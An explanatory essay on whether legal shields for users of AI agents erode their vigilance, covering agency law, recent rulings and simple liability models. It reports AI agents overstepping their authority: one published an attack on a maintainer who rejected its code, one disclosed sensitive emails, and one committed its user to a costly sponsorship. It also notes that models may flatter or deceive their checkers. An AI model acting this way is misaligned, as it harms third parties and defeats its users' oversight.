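# Does Shielding Users from Liability for Delegated AI Actions Erode Their Vigilance?

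## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A liability shield for AI delegation is a legal rule that excuses a person who hands a task to an AI system from paying for some or all of the harm the system causes. The usual objection is that people who do not have to pay for harm will stop checking the system's work. Whether they would depends partly on law and economics, and partly on how well people can keep monitoring machines that nearly always work.

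In a hypothetical case, Ruth owns a bicycle repair shop. She gives an AI agent access to the shop's email account and a card with a $2,000 monthly limit, and tells it to keep parts in stock and deal with suppliers. The agent must get her approval before it emails more than five people at once. It works well for ten weeks, and she gets used to tapping "approve" between repairs. In the eleventh week, some brake pads arrive in unfamiliar packaging. The agent compares a photograph of the box with older ones, wrongly concludes that the pads are counterfeit, and drafts a warning to forty other shops that names the wholesaler. Ruth approves it without opening it. Two shops close their accounts with the wholesaler, which loses about $9,000 in orders. The wholesaler's claim against Ruth fails because, under a statute in her state, the user of an AI agent is not liable for harm the agent does to others.

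Would Ruth have opened the draft if she had stood to lose the $9,000?

Most of what the story describes is now common. *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes solo business owners handing over that kind of work. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, whose agents pay merchants, though a person still has to approve each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that safeguard to be dropped, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a quicker checkout.

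The damaging message has a precedent too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, dated 11 February 2026, describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he closed its code contribution. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh printed the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator claimed not to have read the post before it was published, and to have usually managed the agent with "five to ten word replies with min supervision". Nobody has verified these claims. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

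Ruth's statute is the more speculative part. California law has moved the other way. Since 1 January 2026, defendants there have been barred from arguing that the AI, and not they, caused the harm, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports warnings from all three banks about mistakes made by customers' AI agents.

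### The legal terms

Ruth is the *user*, the person or firm that delegates a task to an AI agent. Agency law, the law about people who act on behalf of others, calls this party the principal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) extends agency law's analysis of principals and agents to people who use AI agents. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as buying, sending or deleting. A chatbot that only suggests wording for Ruth to paste into an email is not an AI agent.

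Under common definitions, an agent already works with little human supervision. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) describes agents as systems that achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision, and Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes them as systems that operate with minimal human oversight. The sensible baseline for judging a liability shield is therefore the patchy checking that users do anyway, since a user who read every step would gain little by delegating.

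The kind of action a user delegates also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it to an outsider. Ruth's tap on "approve" turned a reversible task into an irreversible one, so her attention mattered most at that moment.

A *liability shield* is a rule that frees the user from some or all legal consequences of what the delegated system does. Ruth's shield covers every claim by a third party. A partial shield might leave her liable for her own misconduct. *Delegation Rights* (2026) sketches a scheme in which the account holder is liable for misconduct such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings, while the agent's provider is liable for actions outside the agent's authorised scope. Ruth was only careless, so she would probably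 owe nothing under that scheme either.

Neither version protects users from their own losses. Wagman imagines a family's AI agent that keeps to a $5,000 holiday budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. A shield against other people's claims would not cover that loss, so the family still has good reason to check the dates.

*Vicarious liability* makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault. For example, a bakery must compensate a cyclist whom its delivery driver carelessly knocks down on the job, however well it chose and trained the driver.

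*Accountability* is broader than liability. It means expecting to have to justify or answer for one's conduct, whether or not the law imposes a penalty. If Ruth's business partner goes through the agent's log with her every Friday, she is accountable to him or her for what she approved, and the statute does not change that.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as when a driver with full cover on a hire car stops worrying about tight parking spaces. The concern here is that users may take less care when they are shielded from liability. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) uses the term differently, applying it to the agent's effort, which the user cannot see when paying by the amount of computation.

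### The terms for watching a machine

*Vigilance* is sustained attention to a system in order to notice and correct its errors. Ruth would be vigilant if she read the agent's drafts in week eleven as carefully as she did in week one. Attention is hard to observe directly, so it is more practical to measure the *catch rate*, the share of a system's errors that its human supervisor notices and stops. If the agent makes twenty mistakes in a quarter and Ruth stops twelve, her catch rate is 60%. A low catch rate doesn't always mean low vigilance, because a careful reader who knows nothing about brake pads may still miss the error about the packaging.

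*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually after a run of good performance. Ruth showed the typical pattern when, after ten good weeks, she approved a message to forty businesses without reading it. Checking less is complacent only if the system's reliability doesn't justify it. Reading fewer drafts from an agent that has earned some trust can be a good use of her time, so a drop in checking after a liability shield is introduced would not by itself prove that anything had gone wrong.

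*Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, as when Ruth stops counting the shelves because the agent reports a stock figure. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, Ruth keeps selling a recalled brake pad because the agent's stock report carries no alert about it. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the automation despite contradictory information. For example, the agent tells Ruth to refuse a delivery as counterfeit, and she does so even though the maker's certificate is in the open box.

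Three more terms come from driving, where the rules about who must watch are unusually explicit. In *Level 2 driving*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible, so answering a text while the car holds its lane breaks the rules. In *Level 3 driving*, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as a motorway queue, and the person may look away to answer a text but must take over when asked. The car's timed request to take over is a *transition demand*, for example a chime and a message that the driver has ten seconds to take the wheel. Ruth's arrangement looks like Level 2 on paper, since nothing goes to forty people without her, but she treats it more like Level 3.

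### Three ways a shield and low vigilance could be related

On the *moral hazard view*, people check an AI's work because they would have to pay for the mistakes they missed. Opening a draft takes Ruth a minute, and she does it as long as it saves her more than the minute is worth to her. Economists have a formal model of this calculation. Herbosch describes the same reasoning in a company, which may forgo a safety investment when the precautions cost more than the claims it expects. If a liability shield removes the claims, it also removes Ruth's reason to open the draft.

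Ruth may still have some motive to be vigilant under the shield. Herbosch adds that people and firms also weigh ethics and reputation, and Ruth has to live among the shops she wrote to. The shield removes only the part of her motive that came from legal liability, so the moral hazard view predicts that her vigilance will fall, but not necessarily that it will collapse. Because the shield covers messages that hurt other people but leaves her to pay for bad purchases, the view also predicts that she will become careless about the messages while still checking the orders. If she became equally careless about both, moral hazard would not easily explain it.

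The *attention view* holds that people monitor reliable machines poorly however much they would have to pay for a mistake, so shielding them from liability changes little. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of AI agents have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and its constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. If this is right, the threat of a bill, when she has never received one, will not keep Ruth attentive when she reviews the three-hundredth draft.

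This is a persuasive account of attention, but it does not show that liability is useless, because liability can also affect what owners do before they start watching the agent. An owner who fears a $9,000 claim may set a lower card limit, forbid the agent to write to strangers, or decide against having an agent at all. These are single decisions that need no sustained attention. A shield could therefore leave vigilance unchanged and still make people more careless about what they delegate. Anyone judging a proposed shield needs to consider the two effects separately, since a finding about catch rates is evidence only about vigilance.

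On the *common-cause view*, the law may shield people because they have already stopped being useful monitors. Suppose agents become so fast and reliable that no shop owner can usefully check them, and a legislature decides that it is unfair to make Ruth pay for errors she had no real chance of catching. A later survey would find that shielded users watch very little, while liable users of older, clumsier agents watch more. This would look like moral hazard, even though the shield had caused none of the difference.

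Current proposals would tend to produce this pattern. Herbosch wants users' accountability to scale with their capacity to make informed decisions about deploying the system, and *Delegation Rights* would place responsibility on whoever is best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Both principles are reasonable, but a legislature that followed either would shield the people who monitor worst from liability. British law raises the puzzle in another form, since it gives people in self-driving cars both immunity and permission to look away.

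The Rathbun incident is a small example of this difficulty. Anonymity gave the operator much of the protection that a liability shield would, and by their own account they supervised the agent very little. But they had set it up as a "social experiment" in letting an agent run, which could explain the minimal supervision even if they never thought about liability.

### The evidence that would separate them

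The most direct test would vary only liability, keeping the system and the permission to look away the same. Researchers would give several hundred owners like Ruth the same agent, approval screen, and instructions about when they may leave it to work. They would randomly choose which owners would have to pay real money for harm to outsiders. They would plant identical errors in everyone's agent, allow enough time for a run of good performance to affect the owners' vigilance, and compare catch rates. Random assignment would break any link between having a shield and having been a poor monitor to begin with.

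That comparison isolates moral hazard. The attention view and the common-cause view both predict roughly equal catch rates in the two groups, so the comparison can't distinguish them. To do that, we need a second comparison that holds liability fixed and changes the permission, and then a look at how shielded and liable users differ outside the experiment.

| | Only liability changes | Only the permission to look away changes | Shielded and liable users compared in ordinary life |
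|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard view | Shielded users catch fewer errors | Smaller change, since the bill is the same | Shielded users watch less |
| Attention view | Little change, with catch rates low in both groups | Some fall, from a level that was already low | Little difference where the systems are alike |
| Common-cause view | Little change | Clear fall | Shielded users watch less, because they have different systems and permissions |

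The main test should hold the agent's permission fixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the more an agent may do without asking, the less its principal spends on reviewing it, but the greater the loss from actions the principal would not have chosen. In that account, monitoring falls even though liability stays the same. If a law grants immunity and widens permission at the same time, a later drop in checking could come from either change.

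An equal result in the main test would also need careful interpretation. If the planted errors were too well hidden for anyone to find, both groups would score near zero, which would seem to refute the moral hazard view without having tested it. Trivial stakes would likewise bias the test against that view.

Most of the available evidence falls short of this design. Level 2 and Level 3 driving differ in the car, in whether the driver may look away, and sometimes in the driver's liability. Studies of autopilot monitoring provide much evidence about attention, but they seldom vary who would pay for a missed failure. Accountability experiments require people to justify their decisions, which is different from making them pay for their mistakes. Legal reforms in other fields have changed liability while changing less else, but mostly for people who were not monitoring a machine.

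## Establishing what the user answers for, and what a shield would remove

A liability shield can only remove liability that the user already has, so judging one starts with the law as it stands without the shield. Courts developed most of that law before AI agents existed, for people who act through human assistants. It is easiest to see how it works by imagining that Ruth has a human assistant.

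### If Ruth had hired a person

Suppose Ruth had given the job to Tom, a part-time employee, with the same card, email account and rule about asking before he writes to more than five people. Tom would legally be her agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

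If Tom orders tyres, Ruth owes the supplier the price as long as he has authority to order them. He has *actual authority* if he reasonably believes, from what Ruth has told him, that she wants the tyres. He has *apparent authority* if the supplier reasonably believes he may order them because of something Ruth said or did, such as introducing him as her buyer. So if Ruth privately told Tom to spend no more than $500, that limit may not protect her against a supplier who never heard of it.

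Different rules cover harm to outsiders. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, Ruth is liable for a wrong she authorised or later ratified. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), part of an open-access casebook, gives the example of hiring someone to fight a third person. Ruth's tap on "approve" would probably count as authorisation even if she hadn't read what she was approving, because a signature generally binds people who sign without reading, and a tap is not very different.

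How well Ruth supervised Tom makes no difference under section 7.04, but her care can still matter because the wholesaler would most likely sue for defamation. In most American states, a private business suing for defamation has to show that the speaker was at least careless about the truth, and approving an accusation without opening it is good evidence of carelessness.

Section 7.07 is the rule of vicarious liability, which made the bakery pay for its delivery driver. It covers wrongs that employees commit within the scope of employment, meaning while they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. Ruth would be liable if Tom had carelessly sent the warning without asking. She would escape liability only if he had been acting independently and with no intent to serve the shop, such as by using its account to smear a former landlord. Tom would be liable in all these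 cases, because agents are always liable for their own wrongs.

The usual exception is the independent contractor. If Ruth pays a freelancer for a finished newsletter and leaves the method to the freelancer, she is not ordinarily liable for what goes wrong. A worker is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. Clients must still choose contractors carefully for dangerous jobs, under section 411 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, which a Minnesota Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw quotes. That rule covers physical harm to third parties. Lost orders are not physical harm, so it would not help the wholesaler.

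Finally, Ruth is liable under section 7.05 for her own carelessness in choosing, training, keeping or supervising Tom. H2O gives the example of a pizza shop that knowingly hires a driver who likes to drive blindfolded. Under section 7.06, someone with a legal duty to protect others cannot escape it by handing the job to somebody else.

Of these rules, only section 7.05 depends entirely on the user's own care. The others can make Ruth pay even if she was perfectly careful. A shield that removed only liability without fault would still leave a careless user liable. Removing liability for careless supervision would take away the rule aimed most directly at vigilance. In bills and commentary, "protecting users from liability" often refers to both kinds of shield.

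### Whether these rules reach an AI agent

The rules of agency law, read literally, do not apply to AI systems. The Restatement requires both parties to be persons and the agent to consent. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

If Tom defames the wholesaler, it can sue both him and Ruth, though he may not have $9,000. It can't sue an AI agent, so if Ruth were shielded from liability for an agent's actions, the wholesaler could sue only the agent's provider, which may have a good defence. It would therefore lose more from that shield than from one protecting an ordinary employer.

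Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy also fails for deeper reasons. Agency law assumes that one principal directs one agent. An AI agent's behavior is shaped by the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the agent around it and the user, who cannot see or change most of what the others contributed. Scope of employment is also hard to apply. Courts ask whether an employee was pursuing a private purpose. Software has no private purposes, but some of its failures don't fit as work for the user either. Cheong and colleagues cite an agent that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information because someone other than its owner described the request as urgent. If Ruth's agent did that, it would be unclear whether it was working for her at the time.

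Cheong and colleagues add that liability cannot deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. That is true, but it is a weaker objection to vicarious liability than to the rest of agency law. Making an employer pay for a careful employee's lapse was always partly a way to influence the employer, who decides whom to hire and how closely to check their work. If software can't respond to the threat of liability, there is more reason to direct that threat at a person who can. Cheong and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that whoever is best placed to manage the risk should be liable. They doubt only that the employment test will identify that person.

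Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are more willing to use the analogy. In their view, a user who picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, and one who fails to monitor it may be liable for negligent supervision. Users may also be vicariously liable if they have enough control over the agent, and Gabison and Xian assume for the sake of analysis that they do. They accept that current agents cannot consent. They also warn that users can monitor an agent only if its design lets them see and understand what it is doing, and that some models flatter or deceive the people checking them. So even if the law required reasonable supervision from Ruth, it is unclear how much she could provide.

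The contractor exception produces the strangest result, since a user may escape liability for a deal his own agent made. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao argues that because Heyneman set the goal but not the means, he resembles the client of an independent contractor and should not automatically be liable. If an agent drops the user's goal altogether, Yao would release the user completely and hold the developer liable for a defective design.

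Taken alone, this would reward users for not supervising their agents. The less Ruth interfered with how her agent did its work, the more she would look like a contractor's client and the less she would owe, which would give her a liability shield that no legislature had voted for. Yao limits the problem by adding that a user who knowingly grants blanket authority may share the fault. The Restatement offers a stronger reply, because its test for employees includes the *right* to control the work, whether or not the principal uses it. On that reading, Ruth had control all along because she could have opened every draft, and her failure to use it does not turn her agent into a contractor.

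In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, so existing liability law needs only targeted changes to cover them. Courts have dealt with the supposedly new problems before. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but it is also hard to prove that a doctor's treatment made a sick patient worse. On this approach, a court can ask whether the provider sold a defective product and whether the user was careless in deploying it, without deciding whether software can be an employee.

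The disagreement over whether to treat an AI agent as an employee, a contractor or a product matters less for a shield than it seems. Ruth approved an accusation against a supplier without reading it, which was careless under any of those categories. The law is less certain when a user supervised her agent well and it caused harm anyway. She would be liable if courts extended vicarious liability to AI agents, but probably not if they relied on negligence. A shield for careful users may therefore remove a liability they don't have.

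### What courts and legislatures have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, so he bought two flights. Another page of the website explained that the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

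Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. On 14 February 2024 it rejected that suggestion and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 including interest and fees.

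Air Canada lost *Moffatt*, a negligent misrepresentation claim, because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision does not make companies liable for whatever their AI does, although people often cite it as if it did. The tribunal did not discuss how the airline had tested or monitored the chatbot, so the decision gives little idea of what would have been enough. If a false answer is sufficient to show carelessness, negligence differs very little from liability without fault, but a small-claims decision does not settle that question for other courts.

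A German court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial claims made by its website's chatbot, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Both cases involved businesses whose chatbots misinformed consumers. Ruth's agent acted for her and harmed another business, so the cases undermine the excuse she might try, that the agent was a third party, but they don't establish that she must pay.

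#### Contracts made by machines

In American contract law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) binds people to what their electronic agents do, whether or not anyone looked at the particular transaction, as the drafters' notes explain. The act defines an *electronic agent* as a computer program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. It is a model statute, and 49 states have enacted it, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). Under one state version, the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

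So if Ruth's agent orders 400 brake pads from a supplier's automated shop when she needed 40, she can't get out of the contract merely because she never saw the order. A separate provision lets people avoid some mistaken transactions, but under the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, the mistake must be one that an individual made while dealing with the electronic agent of *another person*. The Vermont Legislature also requires prompt notice, reasonable steps to return what was received, and no use of or benefit from it in the meantime. A customer who mistyped an order to Ruth's agent might qualify, but Ruth would not unless she had made the mistake herself and a court regarded the agent as its provider's rather than hers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the provision more broadly, as letting people avoid transactions by AI shopping agents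 that gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error.

The drafters called an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own, and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. This can be harsher on the user than agency law. An employee who exceeds his authority binds his employer only if the employer made that authority seem real, but the question of authority doesn't arise with a tool. The difference could decide a case like Heyneman's, but the Act leaves other law to settle whether an electronic record counts as a particular person's act, and a court could bring back the limits on authority that way. The drafters also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

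The Act is about transactions. It covers Ruth's orders for parts, but it has nothing to do with the warning to forty shops.

#### California's AB 316

AB 316, the California law against blaming the AI, does cover that kind of harm. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, became chapter 672 of California's statutes on 13 October 2025. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, anyone who developed, modified or used the AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", so the rule applies to users like Ruth. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also covers her agent, since it includes machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

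The section bars the argument that the AI acted by itself, but it does not make anybody liable. Defendants can still raise other arguments, including ones about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Ruth's shop were in California and she had no shield, she could still argue that the two shops were leaving the wholesaler anyway, that the agent's provider should share the blame, or that nobody would have expected the agent to mistake new packaging for a counterfeit. Courts will have to distinguish that last argument from the barred one, because saying that she could not have foreseen how the agent would act comes close to saying that it acted by itself.

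On paper, AB 316 changed little for users. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have used the autonomy defence successfully. Its example of an attempt, *Moffatt*, was a foreign case in which the defence failed. Opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

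The reason given for the bill is more relevant here. According to the Senate analysis, organisations that face liability for negligence are motivated to invest in safety measures, testing and continued monitoring of risks. This is the moral hazard view, used to argue for liability. The analysis offers no evidence for it, and its examples of precautions are mostly company investments, which are different from an owner reading her three-hundredth draft carefully.

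#### A 2026 ruling on access to computers

In the newest ruling, *Amazon v. Perplexity* (4 August 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described an AI agent as a "tool, not a person" under the federal statute against unauthorised access to computers, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), which writes for business owners. The ruling interprets who can "access" a computer under that statute and does not settle who pays for harm in general, though Enterprise DNA is right that owners could face the consequences when their agents misbehave. The ruling is also not a final decision in the case (Goryachev, 2026).

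Agency principles can also work in the user's favour. An essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest argues that courts should presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's access rights, limited to what the task requires. An agent that Ruth sends to check prices on a supplier's website would then be entitled to use her account for that, but not to copy the supplier's customer list.

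### Describing a shield in four parts

A reader can describe any proposed shield by asking whom it protects, from which liability, on what conditions, and who pays instead. Each answer can change how the shield affects users' vigilance.

In Ruth's statute, "the user of an AI agent" might mean Ruth, her company, or the mechanic who taps "approve" while she is at lunch. It would also cover an airline that lets an agent decide refund claims, so a law written with a bicycle shop in mind may also protect Air Canada.

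The second answer should separate four kinds of liability. *Civil* liability means compensating people for harm, which is what the wholesaler wanted. *Contractual* liability means keeping promises or paying for breaking them. Shielding Ruth from that would soon leave her with no suppliers, since nobody would deal with an agent whose orders were not binding. *Regulatory* liability includes fines and the loss of licences. *Criminal* liability usually requires intent or another guilty state of mind. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent cannot have criminal intent, and that if it goes beyond a user's lawful instructions and commits a crime, possibly nobody is responsible. A criminal shield would remove very little in that case, but it removes much more where an offence punishes carelessness, as many driving offences do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024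 is partly a shield of that kind.

A shield's conditions matter only if someone can check whether the user met them. A statute might require the user to supervise reasonably, to keep certain safeguards switched on, or to use an agent that a regulator has approved. Yao would have courts rely on the interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, actions and approvals. A log would show that Ruth approved the warning two seconds after it appeared, but not whether someone who left a draft open for a minute was reading it. The statute should also settle who has the burden of proof, because users have more reason to keep records if they must prove they supervised well than if the injured party must prove they were careless.

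If the statute doesn't name anyone to pay instead, the injured party will often bear the loss. It may be able to sue the provider, but it would have to show that the product was defective or the provider careless. An insurer or a public fund could also pay. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of Cheong and colleagues' paper, notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and limit users' remedies. Those terms shouldn't bind the wholesaler, which never agreed to them. But because Ruth agreed to them, she may recover little from her provider if she has to compensate the wholesaler.

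The table compares three shields in Ruth's case. It assumes that the wholesaler can prove its $9,000 loss, that a court would consider it unreasonable to approve such a message unread, and that none of the statutes names anyone to pay in her place. The $2,500 cap is invented.

| | No shield | Total shield | Shield conditional on reasonable supervision | $2,500 cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
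| Who is protected | Nobody | Ruth and her company | Ruth and her company | Ruth and her company |
| From which liability | None | All civil claims by outsiders | Civil claims by outsiders | Civil damages above the cap |
| On what condition | None | None | She supervised the agent reasonably | None |
| Ruth pays if she approves the draft unread | $9,000 | Nothing | $9,000 | $2,500 |
| Ruth pays if she checks it properly and is still fooled | Nothing under negligence; $9,000 if the agent counts as an employee | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing under negligence; $2,500 if the agent counts as an employee |
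| Who bears the rest | Nobody, or the wholesaler if Ruth owes nothing | The wholesaler, unless the provider is liable | The wholesaler if she supervised reasonably, unless the provider is liable | The wholesaler, unless the provider is liable |

Where liability requires carelessness, the legal value of reading the draft is the difference between the two payment rows. That difference is $9,000 with no shield or with the conditional shield, $2,500 under the cap and nothing under the total shield. The conditional shield therefore leaves Ruth with as much legal reason to be vigilant as she had before. If courts already apply negligence to people like her, it also adds almost no protection. Its main benefit would be certainty, provided that the statute explained what counts as reasonable supervision.

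That definition could defeat the purpose of the conditional shield if it is too loose or too strict. If tapping to approve on a screen were enough, Ruth would have met the condition without opening anything, and the shield would work like the total one. If she had to verify every factual claim in every draft, she would gain nothing from the shield and little from the agent.

The cap is weak in a different way, because it reduces Ruth's legal reason to check hardest for the messages that could do the most damage. She would pay in full for harms below $2,500, but above that she would pay the same whether the wholesaler lost $9,000 or $90,000. The statute would also have to specify whether forty emails count as one incident or forty, since forty separate caps would total $100,000 and would not reduce the $9,000 claim.

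The total shield leaves open whether an owner who deliberately misuses an agent is protected. Ruth's statute covers harm that "the agent" does to others. If she had told her agent to spread a rumour she knew was false, a court might decide that the harm was hers and not the agent's. A careful drafter would expressly exclude deliberate wrongdoing rather than leave the question to the court.

Ruth would still bear her own losses under any of the three shields, and other people could still penalise her without going to court. The wholesaler might stop supplying her. After Heyneman told the organisers in Davos that he could not pay for the sponsorship, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

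## What theory predicts a shield will do to care

Whether a $9,000 bill would have made Ruth open the draft depends on how much effort opening it would have taken and how much she expected it to save. Economists have studied that trade-off for drivers, polluters and manufacturers since the 1970s, and much of their theory applies to a user approving an AI's action.

### How liability pays for care

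*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models a person who can spend x on care. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. The best outcome for society minimizes x + p(x)h, so care is worth adding until the next dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose Ruth's agent causes $20 of expected harm to other businesses each week if she reads none of its drafts. Ten minutes of reading costs her $5 in working time and cuts the expected harm to $10. Another ten minutes costs another $5 but only cuts the harm to $6. The total cost of harm and reading time is $20 with no reading, $15 with ten minutes and $16 with twenty, so ten minutes is best.

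*Strict liability* makes her pay for any harm she causes, however careful she was. She then bears those totals herself, so she reads for ten minutes. With no liability, she pays only for the reading, so she doesn't read. Under *negligence*, she pays for harm only if she took less care than the court's standard. If the standard is ten minutes, meeting it costs her $5 and reading nothing costs her $20, so she again reads for ten minutes. A shield that left her with a fifth of the harm would make her stop reading altogether rather than just read less, because reading nothing would cost her $4 and reading for ten minutes would cost her $7.

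Strict liability and negligence give Ruth different incentives once she can also choose how much to delegate. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules on incentives alone, assuming that everyone is risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Under negligence, a careful Ruth doesn't pay for the $10 of harm that remains, so she keeps the agent if it is worth more than $5 a week to her. Under strict liability, she keeps it only if it is worth more than $15, its full cost including the harm. So even a shield that preserved negligence could lead to too much delegation if strict liability would otherwise have applied.

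Negligence also can't enforce care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and how attentively Ruth reads is similarly hard to observe. Her log can't show whether she was reading, so a court can effectively require only that she keep drafts open. Strict liability gives her a reason to read them properly, because she pays for the harm whatever the log shows. But negligence could also produce too much checking. A driver controls a general habit of attention but not every momentary lapse, and a court may judge the lapse. Shavell expects people in that position to take extra care as a margin of safety.

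Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, solved for contracts a version of the problem of how much to use an imperfect log. An employer sees a worker's results but not the effort behind them, and the results depend partly on luck. Other evidence about the worker, even if imperfect, is worth using when it reveals something about effort that the results do not. By that test, Ruth's two-second approval is useful evidence, but a draft left open for a minute is useful only if careless users tend to leave a different record.

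### The checking rule

On an approval screen, the choice is usually between reviewing an action and letting it through. Shavell has a simple version of the theory for choices like this, in which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the fall in its probability. If an agent errs with probability p and a review catches a share d of its errors, reviewing lowers the probability of harm by d × p. A user who bears only a share b of the harm therefore reviews an action if

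c < d × p × H × b

where c is the cost of the review, d the catch rate, p the error probability the user believes, and H the harm an error would do.

Suppose a review costs $1 of the user's time and an error would do $400 of harm. The table shows what the review is worth to four users.

| | Catch rate (d) | Believed error probability (p) | Share of harm borne (b) | Value of the review | Does the user review? |
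|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1 | $1.40 | Yes |
| Shielded from four-fifths of the harm | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.2 | $0.28 | No |
| Fully liable, but poor at spotting errors | 0.3 | 0.005 | 1 | $0.60 | No |
| Fully liable, but believes errors are a quarter as common | 0.7 | 0.00125 | 1 | $0.35 | No |

The last two users skip the review even though they would be fully liable, so a shield could not make them less vigilant. On the attention view, most users end up like these two, and there is evidence that d falls with practice.

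A shield stops a review only if the review costs more than it is worth to the user with the shield but less than it is worth without it. Dividing c by the product of d, p and H ($1.40 here) gives 0.71, and checking is worthwhile only if the user bears at least this share of the harm. A shield that cut b from 1 to 0.8 would therefore change nothing, but one that cut it to 0.6 would end the review. If the threshold is above 1, the user won't check even when fully liable.

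A legislator may find it easier to think of the band as a range of harms. With the same c, d and p, a fully liable user reviews any action that could do more than $286 of harm, while a user who bears a fifth of the harm reviews only those that could do more than $1,429. The shield stops reviews of actions whose potential harm falls between those amounts. If the user bears none of the harm, the band has no upper end, so the shield stops reviews of even the most harmful actions.

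Ruth's draft could do $9,000 of harm. Under the table's first set of assumptions, checking it was worth $31.50 to her if she was fully liable and $8.75 under the $2,500 cap. Opening the draft would take a dollar's worth of her time, so it made sense either way. If catching the error required a phone call to the manufacturer that took $20 worth of her time, the call would have made sense only if she was fully liable. The cap is therefore more likely to discourage thorough checks than quick ones.

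Under the total shield, she would have opened the draft only if she expected a mistake to cost her more than $286 in other ways, such as a supplier refusing to deal with her. But if ten good weeks had convinced her that fewer than one draft in 6,300 was wrong, opening it would not have been worth a dollar to her even under full liability.

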